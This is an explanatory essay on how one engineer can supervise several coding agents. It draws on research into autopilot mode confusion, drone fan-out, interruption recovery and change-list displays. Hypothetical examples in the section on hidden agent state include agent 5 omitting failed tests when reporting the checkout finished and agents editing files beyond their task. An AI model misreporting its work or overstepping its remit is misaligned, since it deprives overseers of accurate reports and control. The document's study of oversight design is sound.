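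If the agents can ask for attention, the engineer doesn't have to guess which one to check, but several may ask at once. Senders and colleagues proposed treating such requests as a queue, because they assumed that a person can attend to only one thing at a time. Suppose each of six agents asks a question every ten minutes on average, and each answer takes a minute. The engineer is busy 60% of the time, and by a standard queueing formula, a question waits about 45 seconds before the engineer gets to it. If each agent asks every seven minutes, the average wait rises to three minutes. The formula assumes that questions arrive at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting, so it somewhat overstates the delay if agents stop work while they wait.

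### When the display leaves something out

Aviation researchers have studied a problem similar to hidden-state errors, called mode confusion, in which a pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods described the problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). With simpler machines, the mode changes only when the operator changes it. The automation in a modern airliner can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft nears its chosen altitude. Pilots therefore have to keep track of the mode even when they haven't touched the controls, and the same input can have a different effect than it had a minute earlier.

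In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 people died. Investigators couldn't establish the cause, but considered it likely that the pilots had confused two autopilot modes. The pilots seem to have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or less than 1,000 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, and the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute. The display where the pilots set the descent showed "−33" for the vertical speed; it would have shown "−3.3" for the angle.

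| | At Strasbourg, on the likely explanation |
|---|---|
| What the automation was doing | Descending at 3,300 feet a minute |
| What the display showed | "−33", with a separate indication of the mode |
| What the pilots believed | The aircraft was descending at 3.3 degrees |

The cockpit displays did show the mode, so it wasn't strictly hidden, but displaying a fact can do little to correct a wrong belief. Here the difference was easy to miss, and the number looked like the one the pilots expected.

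Coding agents can have modes too. Agent 5, for example, might ask before changing a file in one mode but not in another. If the screen shows only "running" in both modes, the engineer may assume that agent 5 will ask before changing the checkout, even though it has already changed files there.

### How much a warning can reveal

A supervisor can sometimes infer a hidden state from an imperfect sign. Suppose 5% of agents are off course, and the screen shows a warning for 60% of those agents and for 10% of the agents that are on course. Using all three percentages, the supervisor can work out that an agent with a warning has a 24% chance of being off course.

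Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 50 are off course and 950 are on course. The warning appears for 30 of the 50 and for 95 of the 950. That makes 125 warnings in total, of which 30 are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(off course, given a warning) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

An agent with a warning is therefore about five times as likely to be off course as an average agent, but it is still probably on course. Of the 875 agents without a warning, 20 (about 2%) are off course. The engineer should look first at the agents with warnings, but can't assume the others are all on course.

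This remaining 2% matters more when there are several agents. If the engineer's six agents go off course independently and none shows a warning, there is still a 13% chance that at least one is off course. Agent 3 could be rewriting all the date code even though the engineer was right to worry less about it when no warning appeared.

The result also depends on how many agents are off course. If 20% are, as might happen on an unfamiliar project, an agent that triggers the same warning has a 60% chance of being off course, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. An engineer who learned to ignore warnings on easy jobs would then ignore many more correct ones.

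### What is hidden in a language-model agent

A language-model agent produces many records that a supervisor could read, but the most useful facts may be missing from the screen or buried in a long log. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe records scattered across parts of the system that can change or disappear. The engineer's screen could hide several important facts:

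- The agent's current plan, such as agent 3's plan to rewrite all the date code.
- What has dropped out of its context, the text that the model can take into account at once. Suppose the engineer told agent 4 this morning not to mention an unreleased search filter. If its software has since removed or shortened the early messages to make room, agent 4 may no longer have that instruction.
- Its sub-agents, which are other agents that it starts to do part of the work. Agent 5 might have one writing the checkout and another testing it, while the screen shows only agent 5.
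- Messages between agents. The tester may report that two tests failed, and agent 5 may leave this out when it tells the engineer that the checkout is finished.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that sub-agents can join a system after its testers have approved it. They also warn that an agent that keeps information between sessions may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. The engineer's general knowledge of how agent 5 works can therefore also go out of date.

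Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so it is an imperfect guide to what the agent is doing. Sometimes the supervisor can't read the reasoning at all. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which examines how coding agents work in different programming languages, users couldn't see the reasoning of the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

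Even if the screen showed everything, there would be far too much to read. Coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Both figures appear in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The agents' speed comes from *TraceLab* (Kan Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding-agent workloads. The reading speed is based on Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review, which estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. *ParallelPilot* converts this to tokens by counting each token as three-quarters of a word.

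On these figures, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads. The gap is probably wider for code, which takes longer to understand than ordinary prose. But agents spend time waiting for tests and other tools, so they don't write continuously.

If each of the six agents writes at the lower speed for a quarter of the time, together they produce about 51 tokens a second, nearly ten times as fast as the engineer can read. The engineer doesn't need to read every token to supervise them. But somebody has to choose what to show, and the rest is hidden unless the engineer opens the log.

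### Why the two problems make each other worse

Looking at the same incomplete display more often doesn't reveal what it leaves out. If a warning appears beside agent 2, the chance that the agent is off course is 24%, however many times the engineer looks at the warning. An engineer who mistook each look for new evidence would put the chance at 65% after the second look and 92% after the third. To learn more, the engineer has to check something else, such as the list of files the agent has changed.

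A display with no warnings also becomes less reassuring as time passes. Suppose agents go off course at random, once every ten hours on average, and stay off course until somebody corrects them. Half an hour after a thorough check, an agent without a warning has about a 2% chance of being off course. After three hours without another thorough check, the chance is 13%, although the screen looks the same. Frequent glances at the status column could easily make the engineer feel up to date while this chance grows.

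A complete display is no help either if the engineer reads it too late. Suppose agent 6 chooses the wrong version of the payments library and installs it two minutes later. The screen shows the chosen version only 60% of the time, and the engineer checks agent 6 every three minutes. There is a two-thirds chance that a check falls within those two minutes, so the chance of catching the mistake is:

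0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40

If the engineer checks at least every two minutes, the chance rises to 60%, but checking even more often doesn't raise it further. If the screen always shows the version but the engineer still checks every three minutes, the chance is 67%. To catch the mistake every time, the engineer needs both a screen that always shows the version and checks at least every two minutes.

But a fuller display may take longer to read. If each check takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the engineer returns to agent 6 only every six minutes, and the chance of catching the mistake falls to 33%, lower than with the incomplete display. The engineer's beliefs about the other agents also go out of date more often. A fuller display is therefore useful only if the engineer can find the important facts quickly, or if an alert points them out.

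Delegation between agents can make both problems worse. Richard and colleagues argue that delegation weakens the supervisor's understanding of the system and leaves less time to step in. If agent 5 hands the checkout to two sub-agents, the code may change twice as fast, but the engineer will still see only one row marked "running".

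## Simulator experiments on how many vehicles one person can supervise

In the 2000s, each of the largest military drones needed several operators. Armed forces wanted one operator to supervise several vehicles instead, so researchers tried to work out how many one person could handle.

Many of their estimates start from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a supervisor can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor must then attend to the agent to bring it back to good performance. Together they give the fan-out, the estimated number of agents that one person can supervise at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that other researchers had proposed for robots on the ground:

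fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Suppose each of the engineer's coding agents works well for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six agents. While the first agent works alone for ten minutes, the engineer has time to help five others for two minutes each.

This schedule works only if the agents need help one at a time and the engineer notices each one immediately. It also leaves no time to rest. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the engineer could supervise only about four agents, even if they never needed help at the same time.

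### Three kinds of delay

Cummings and Mitchell give three reasons why an agent in trouble may have to wait. First, the supervisor needs time to solve the problem after turning to it, including time to reorient, such as by working out what the agent has already tried. Second, the supervisor may be busy with another agent, so a queue forms. Third, the supervisor may have lost situation awareness and not realise that the agent needs help, perhaps because of an outdated belief about its state.

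The time spent solving the problem is already part of interaction time, so the revised formula adds only the other two delays:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing delay + lost-awareness delay) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays by having twelve people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most were military officers or trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a real drone. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, keep the drones out of dangerous areas and answer a commander's questions. In most conditions they also had to arm and fire the weapons.

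After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four levels of automation. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) had described the same experiment in more detail, including how well people did at each level.

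| Level of automation | What the software did | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's deadlines and next action in a table | Middling scores, high workload and the most strikes on wrong targets |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a timeline | Middling scores, low workload and few strikes on wrong targets |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested which targets to postpone | The lowest scores and longest delays when plans changed often |
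| Management by exception | Armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | The highest scores and shortest delays, but more strikes on wrong targets than passive or active |

The drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while operators dealt with their problems, 35.0 seconds in queues and 263.7 seconds because operators had lost awareness. These figures seem to be session totals, because they divide in about the same proportions as the total waiting time. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

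Including these delays in the formula lowered the predicted number of drones in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest under management by exception. The automation handled arming and firing, which left the operators with less to do, but they still had to notice when a drone was heading into danger or needed a new plan.

If the engineer's delays had the same proportions, two minutes of interaction would come with about 0.9 minutes in a queue and 6.5 minutes before the engineer noticed the problem. The fan-out would be:

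10 / (2 + 0.9 + 6.5) + 1 ≈ 2.1

The engineer could supervise two agents, not six. Removing the queues would raise this only to 2.2, but noticing every problem immediately would raise it to about 4.5. On these figures, a reliable alert would help the engineer far more than a faster way to answer questions.

The example probably exaggerates the loss, because the 81.5 seconds cover only the time when a drone was already in trouble, and operators also spent time on drones that were doing fine. The delays also depend on the number of agents: an engineer who cut back from six to two would have shorter queues and less to keep track of, so the real limit would probably lie somewhere in between.

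### Was it really lost awareness?

The researchers inferred lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the operator was neither dealing with it nor doing anything else. But an operator who seems idle may be working out what to do, so some of the 263.7 seconds could be thinking time.

Mitchell and colleagues found that operators with longer lost-awareness delays had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an operator who forgets to fire and leaves a drone circling over its target lengthens the delay and may also lose the points for that target.

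The researchers also tried to measure awareness by asking questions during the task. The answers didn't agree with ratings based on what an observer saw, so the researchers kept only the ratings. The lost-awareness delay was itself one of the four signs used for those ratings. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness complain about, because the same inactivity is treated as both evidence of poor awareness and its result. The experiment shows that drones spent most of their waiting time with nobody acting on their problems, but it is less clear how much of that time an alert would have saved.

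Cummings and Mitchell couldn't say how much of the 81.5 seconds operators spent reorienting themselves. The software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when the operator sent it a command, but not when the operator had understood the situation.

### Management by exception and the wrong targets

In management by exception, the automation acts unless the supervisor objects in time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) places it at level six on a ten-level scale, where level one is fully manual and level ten ignores the human.

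Management by exception gave the best results on several measures in the drone experiment, but not all the differences were reliable. When plans changed often, people scored significantly higher with it than with active automation, though not significantly higher than with the manual or passive versions.

During each session, messages told the operators to spare certain targets that had been on the original list. The operators destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in the harder session. In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues call these targets friendly and warn that management by exception led to more strikes on them. It did lead to more than the passive and active levels, but manual operators made the most. The differences between levels were far from significant (p = 0.878), as expected with eight errors and three people per level.

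The reason for the concern is still sound. Under manual control, the operator has to fire at the wrong target for a mistake to happen, but under management by exception the operator only has to do nothing for 30 seconds. Suppose agent 1 announces that it will delete the old customer table in 30 seconds unless the engineer objects. If the engineer checks each agent every three minutes and gets no alert, the chance of seeing the notice in time is only one in six.

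Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping management by exception for routine work and using a different method for critical events. For example, the engineer could let agent 4 save drafts of its help pages unless told otherwise, but make agent 1 wait for approval before it deletes anything.

The poor results with active automation surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had favoured software that makes suggestions and leaves the decision to a person. But even a correct warning can do harm if it draws attention from something more urgent. Here, the warnings about busy periods led people to keep rearranging the schedule up to 15 minutes ahead. They repeatedly asked to postpone targets, often too late to get approval, while drones elsewhere needed help.

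Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One operator tried several times to reroute a drone, then gave up on its remaining targets and did well with two of the other three drones. Another tried to keep all four going and missed targets or deadlines with each. When the second operator finally sent one drone home, the other three did much better. An engineer with too many agents might likewise get more done by pausing two of them.

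### Telling people which robot to help

If people are slow to notice which vehicle needs attention, software could choose the vehicle for them. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, using simulated robots that searched a building for 22 objects. The operator had eight minutes, scored a point for every object the robots brought out and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for work such as interpreting camera images.

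In the first study, 16 people each worked with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. People collected no more objects with eight robots than with six, and they lost more robots. They could have scored about as well with eight as with six by leaving two robots outside, but only three of the 16 did so. Most sent in too many and then had to rush them out in the last minute.

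Crandall and colleagues used these data to simulate the whole team, including how robots fared with and without help, how long people took to choose a robot, and which one they chose. The researchers then searched for a better order of priorities for each minute of the mission. The best order they found gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. They predicted it would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points.

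In the second study, twelve new people supervised eight robots in each of three ways:

- In manual mode, they chose which robot to help.
- In guided mode, they still chose, but the software highlighted the robots it recommended.
- In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the software chose the robot.

The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, although the three modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.609). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The test also seems to have treated the 36 missions as flights by 36 different people, which makes it less sensitive.

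The result was disappointing partly because people spent about 1.6 seconds longer with each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode. Crandall and colleagues think that people who hadn't chosen the robot needed more time to understand its situation. The difference gives a rough idea of how much time reorientation takes, which the drone experiment couldn't measure separately. An engineer whom software sent to agent 2's log without explanation would probably need much more time, because nine failed repairs take longer to understand than a robot's position on a map.

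A computer upgrade between the two studies also made the predictions inaccurate. It made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15 and raised scores. The researchers had to correct for this before they could test their model. Its predictions matched the results only after they also put in the longer interaction times from automatic mode, which nobody could have known in advance.

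Guidance did have some benefits. Participants reported a lower workload in automatic mode, though many were frustrated that they couldn't pick a robot themselves. Eight of the twelve liked guided mode best, and several said it drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. But they didn't follow its recommendations closely. Their choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time in guided mode, compared with 50% in manual mode, which didn't show them.

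Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide a supervisor's attention without dictating it. The scores don't establish this, since guided mode did no better than manual mode. A better argument is that the software's model will sometimes be wrong, and a supervisor who can ignore a bad recommendation loses little by seeing it. For the engineer, the software would highlight agent 1's row and show the reason beside it, rather than switch the screen to agent 1.

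### Out of the loop

A supervisor has little reason to pay attention to automation that needs little help. When it fails, the supervisor may be slow to notice the failure, understand it and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had over the task.

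*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the later research. It describes an accident in which an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in clear weather after its crew became so absorbed in a cockpit light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

An experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues also describe, suggests that the problem is worse for people who have several jobs at once, as an engineer with six agents always does. People who watched simulated engine gauges by hand detected over 70% of the faults. When automation watched the gauges and people had two other tasks, they missed many more of the faults that the automation failed to catch. The drop in detection disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

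It also matters which part of the job the automation takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with 30 people, operators recovered less well from automation failures when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of fault diagnosis by Manzey and co-workers. An automated aid generally improved people's work, but about half accepted a wrong diagnosis when it gave one, and those with the most automation were worse at taking over by hand.

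Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by how much it did, so a system that chooses an action ranks above one that only analyses information, and a system that makes one recommendation ranks above one that lists several options. Johnson (2025) summarises the findings as a trade-off in which people with more automation did better in routine operation and had less work, but had poorer awareness and recovered less well from failures.

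The value of this trade depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose giving agent 6 more freedom saves the engineer two minutes on each library but adds 40 minutes to the repair when an update goes wrong. The engineer saves time overall only if fewer than one update in twenty goes wrong. If a bad update could also stop customers from paying, the failure rate would have to be even lower.

The drone experiment only partly fits this pattern. People using management by exception had the best ratings for understanding the current situation, apparently because they had more time to look at the map, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. The software never failed in a way that forced them to fire the weapons by hand, so the experiment didn't test the kind of recovery that suffers most in the other studies.

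In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning challenge the use of such results to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find. If they are right, a designer can't use a ranking based on simpler tasks to choose the right amount of automation for six coding agents. The 18 experiments would still be a good reason to test how engineers cope when an agent fails, since a trial in which everything works would show only the benefits of automation.

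### Correcting the wrong thing

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out which agent, or which of their own decisions, caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The player had five aircraft and decided every minute how many to send to attack an enemy carrier and how many to defend their own. One AI adviser recommended a number for attack and another a number for defence. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games of up to seven minutes.

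The advisers had learned by trial and error in a simplified version of the game, and their advice wasn't the best available. Players scored higher when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several together as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, but many defended the same way as before. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, because they saw the result only after a series of choices. Players also became more cautious after heavy defeats than after big wins (p = 0.043), but this difference wasn't significant when the researchers included less extreme results.

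The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect. Players may have held back their attacks to save aircraft for defence, a reasonable response to losing even if not the best one. The main analysis of attack timing also included only pairs of games where the player kept the same overall defensive strategy, so it left out people who had corrected their defence. A second analysis allowed for some changes in defence and found a similar pattern.

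The experiment also had no version with immediate feedback or with a single adviser, so it can't show that the delay or the second adviser caused the players' poor corrections. They might have made the same corrections with one adviser or none.

But the engineer could realistically face this problem. If the gift-card checkout fails, the cause may be agent 3, which rewrote the date code that checks whether a card has expired. The engineer would naturally suspect agent 5, which built the checkout, but in that case giving agent 5 stricter instructions would do nothing to prevent the next failure. A record of which agent changed each file, and when, would help more than a list of failed tasks.

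### From simulated drones to coding agents

The number of vehicles one person can supervise varies widely across these experiments. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulator studies in which people controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, people could manage 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft that other researchers had found for air traffic controllers. Operators can supervise fewer vehicles when they have to do more by hand, so the limit depends on the task and the system as much as on the person.

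The drone sessions also lasted only half an hour, the robot missions eight minutes and the naval games at most seven, while an engineer may supervise agents all day. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, review studies in which people became slower and less accurate at switching between tasks over one to three hours, though one study found no such change. In another study, professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. They took more unnecessary actions, such as braking too much, when moderately tired, but when extremely tired they instead failed to act when they should have. A tired engineer might therefore leave agents waiting longer than the half-hour sessions suggest.

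Mitchell and colleagues say that their operators were not experts and that more training could have cut the lost-awareness delay considerably. An engineer who has supervised the same kind of agent for months might do much better than someone with two hours of training.

The researchers also scheduled the problems. In the drone sessions, events required a new plan every two to four minutes on average, so people had good reason to stay alert. Real automation may fail far less often, and Gouraud and colleagues report that people who work with very reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A simulator session with thirteen problems therefore gives little evidence of how quickly an engineer would notice the first serious problem in a month.

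Finally, the simulated vehicles were simple. A drone could do six things, such as fly to a target, circle or fire, and Crandall and colleagues sorted their robots into five states. The drones were also identical and independent, as the fan-out formula requires, but coding agents often aren't independent. If the engineer spends two minutes helping agent 5 with the checkout, agent 3 may undo the work five minutes later because both are editing the same files.

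Because each drone had so few possible states, the researchers could program the simulator to recognise when one was in trouble and time how long it waited. To do the same for agent 3, people would first have to agree on when its work became unacceptable. That might have been when it opened a second file, began to rewrite code that already worked, or first touched something that agent 5 needed. Each choice gives a different neglect time, and therefore a different fan-out.

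## Experiments on interruptions, missed changes and displays that help

Helping one agent is part of the engineer's job, but while the engineer spends four minutes helping agent 5 with the gift-card checkout, nobody is supervising the other five agents. If each of those changes state every five minutes on average, each has a 55% chance of changing during the four minutes. On average, nearly three of the five will have changed.

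Much of the research on interruptions uses tasks that don't change while the person is away, such as programming a video recorder. A person who returns to such a task only has to remember what they were doing. A supervisor has more to do. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide a supervisor's recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, recalling the goal afterwards, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean and how to respond. The engineer may remember that agent 2's log comes next and still not know that agent 1 has stopped to ask a question.

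### How people catch up after looking away

In *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton studied interruptions that came from the supervisor's own work. People guided several drones around hazards to their destinations. In one condition, they also had to complete a short sub-task with one drone before returning to the rest, and their eyes then moved in a distinctive pattern.

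Gartenberg and other co-workers studied this recovery in two more experiments in 2014. In the first, people watched short videos of someone else supervising vehicles, and some were interrupted before answering questions about the situation. In the second, people guided the vehicles to their targets themselves. They either worked without a break or had to leave the vehicles to do a visual search in another panel of the screen.

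While recovering from an interruption, people looked at each object for less time, scanned more objects, were more likely to look again at objects they had already seen, and took longer to act (the resumption lag). The researchers explain this with the memory-for-goals theory, which holds that people forget their goals unless something reminds them. On this account, people scan more to make up for the forgetting, and the familiar objects remind them of what they had planned.

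Another explanation is that people build a new picture of the situation because the old one no longer applies. Dario Salvucci has argued that people returning to a practical task reconstruct the situation because a single memory wouldn't be enough to resume from. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, favour this view for tasks that keep changing. The four signs fit both explanations. An experimenter could distinguish between them by freezing the vehicles during half of the interruptions. If people scan just as much when nothing has moved, fading memory is the more likely cause.

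A long resumption lag isn't always bad. An engineer who turns from agent 5 and immediately tells agent 1 to carry on copying records has a very short lag but is acting on an outdated belief. Spending ten seconds reading the rows first would prevent the mistake, but it would be scored as worse performance in most of these experiments.

After an interruption, people also use their memory of where they were looking. Ratwani and Trafton (2008) found that people resumed very close to where they had left off, and that spatial interrupting tasks disrupted them more than nonspatial ones. This memory works well if the task hasn't changed during the interruption. But it leads the engineer back to agent 2's row, where the work stopped, when the urgent change may be in agent 1's.

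*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes harmed performance in reading, visual search and monitoring. The effect on monitoring was not proportional to the length of the interruption, so designers can't assume that halving an interruption halves the harm.

### Changes that nobody sees happen

A supervisor who returns to the screen may not notice what has changed. People usually notice a change because the movement or flicker draws their eyes. Durlach and Chen explain in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays* that this signal is lost if the change happens during a blink, a screen flash or a jump in the display. People may then look straight at the changed object without noticing the change, which psychologists call change blindness. In a typical laboratory test, people see two pictures of the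 same scene with a short blank between them, and they need considerable time and effort to find a prominent object that has changed.

DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested change blindness on a combat display with only eight objects of interest. Participants did the work of naval command staff, which combined visual search, judging threats and talking over the radio. In nearly a third of the trials, they needed two or more selections to identify the changed object. In 15% of the trials, they made three wrong selections and then did no better than random guessing.

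If people had guessed at random from the start, they would have needed more than one selection in seven trials out of eight, so they did notice most of the changes. But eight objects is not many more than six agents, and people in these trials were asked to find a change, whereas an engineer using a status screen normally gets no notice that there is one to find.

Larger displays make this harder. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes had people watch about 50 simulated aircraft. Without any aid, people missed 30% of the important changes that happened while they were watching and up to 48% of those that happened during interruptions.

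People identify fewer changes than they expect to. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, by Smallman and St. John, describes an earlier experiment in which people with an ordinary display correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence fell by 26% once they had tried the task. A developer who has never tested their own ability to spot changes might therefore see no need for help.

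### A list of what changed

Smallman's remedy was a tool called CHEX ("Change History Explicit"). It detects important changes and lists each one in a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words such as "speed increased". Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlights its rows.

The first experiment tested whether the link between table and map mattered. One group had only the map, while others also had a plain table, a plain table with red circles around the changed aircraft, or CHEX. People had to find the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. The plain table helped, but adding red circles brought no further improvement. On the busier map, which had 40 aircraft, people with CHEX identified changes 80% faster than those with only the map and 40% faster than those with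 the circles. The circles all looked alike, so they didn't show which change to deal with first.

In the experiment by St. John and colleagues, 35 people each used one of five displays, seven to a display. Every 15-minute session had about 36 important changes and five interruptions, three of 30 seconds and two of two minutes. The screen went blank during the interruptions, but the aircraft kept moving.

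| Display | What it added to the map | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | People reported about 60% of changes, taking 17 seconds while watching and 23 seconds after an interruption |
| Basic replay | A fast replay from the start of the last interruption | About 60% reported, taking 22 and 32 seconds |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed | Nearly 80% reported |
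| Markers only | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but more wrong reports than with any other display |
| CHEX | A table of changes linked to the map | All changes reported, taking 1 and 10 seconds |

The times exclude the interruptions themselves. People with CHEX still took longer after an interruption, probably because they came back to several changes at once.

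People in the group with only markers could see from a red triangle that an aircraft had changed, but not how, so they often guessed. This is why a list needs words. With only an "updated" badge beside agent 3, the engineer would also have to guess, while "Changed 12 more files" would show what the agent had done.

These results somewhat overstate the benefit of CHEX. The task was to report important changes, and the software detected exactly the changes that the researchers counted as important, so people with CHEX had little to do except copy from its table. St. John and colleagues also recruited some participants from their own company, which was developing the tool.

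Real software would miss some changes. If a list caught 80% of the important changes in the engineer's agents and the engineer stopped looking for others, that would still be better than the 60% that people found unaided. But the missed 20% would be the changes that the list's designers had failed to anticipate, not a random selection.

### Why people like replay

Many people expect replay to work better than a table, including, in the experience of St. John and colleagues, many human-factors professionals. Replay is familiar from video, and it shows events as they happened, so people can watch a change instead of inferring it. The researchers call this faith in lifelike displays "naive realism".

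But people watching a replay still have to spot one aircraft changing course among 50 moving aircraft. They are bad at this at normal speed, and the replay runs 20 times faster. They also aren't watching the current situation while it plays. A replay started right after a two-minute interruption took six seconds, and one started two minutes later took twelve.

Participants with basic replay used it about 32 times in each session, although there were only five interruptions, and they used it as often in the last session as in the first. If an average replay took six seconds, they spent more than three of every 15 minutes watching replays. They apparently never noticed how little the replays helped, perhaps because nothing on the screen showed them what they had missed.

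In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought that a better replay might work well. They criticized the earlier tool for not highlighting events or letting people choose which ones to replay. The first criticism applies only to the basic version, because the other version marked each change. Their own design put a bookmark on a timeline for every event. In one version, selecting a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. In the other, people could also play back any stretch at about ten times normal speed.

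Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. They left six times for a room next door, where they spent about two minutes finding places on an online map. Those with either kind of timeline detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one, but only three students used each version. Recovery times did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.632). Scott and colleagues also report that the timelines significantly improved simple decisions, but the p-value was 0.102, just above the lenient threshold of 0.1 they had set.

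The students mostly used replay when the situation had changed in a complicated way. In one case, a danger area had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the better detour was to the north. A single entry reading "new danger area" would not have shown which way it was moving. After complicated changes like this, people with bookmarks tended to recover faster than those with animation, perhaps because they could skip the uneventful parts. The timeline seemed to slow people down after simple changes, and several found it cluttered.

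In a later experiment, some of the same researchers tested an aid for recovering from interruptions with people playing a mission commander who oversaw a team of drone operators. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that people with the aid recovered faster and more accurately.

A list is the better way for the engineer to find out that agents 3 and 5 have both changed the checkout. Replay might then help establish which agent changed what first, provided the engineer can jump straight to those edits.

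### When a list makes things worse

Hodgetts and colleagues tested a table of changes in a task that involved more than reporting changes. Sixty-two students defended a ship in four-minute simulations. They classified each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless from five facts about it, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. One group had the table, a simplified version of CHEX, another had a timeline of when each aircraft would come closest to the ship, and a third had neither.

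Both aids made performance worse. After interruptions, students who had an aid took longer to resume, their decisions stayed slow for longer, and they defended the ship less well. Eye tracking suggested that students without an aid looked more widely over the display, while those with one may have concentrated too narrowly.

The same two aids had improved situation awareness in an earlier study with the same simulation. People can therefore know more about a situation and still handle it less well, if gaining that knowledge takes time and attention they need to act.

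The number of aircraft may also explain some of the difference from the CHEX results. At most ten aircraft were on the screen at once, compared with about 50 in the experiment by St. John and colleagues. A list saves a lot of searching when there are 50 aircraft, because nobody can check that many quickly, but with ten it may save less time than it takes to read. Neither experiment varied the number enough to test this, but six coding agents are closer to ten aircraft than to 50. However, a status row leaves out far more about an agent than a radar symbol does about an aircraft, so the engineer would need longer to check each agent without a list.

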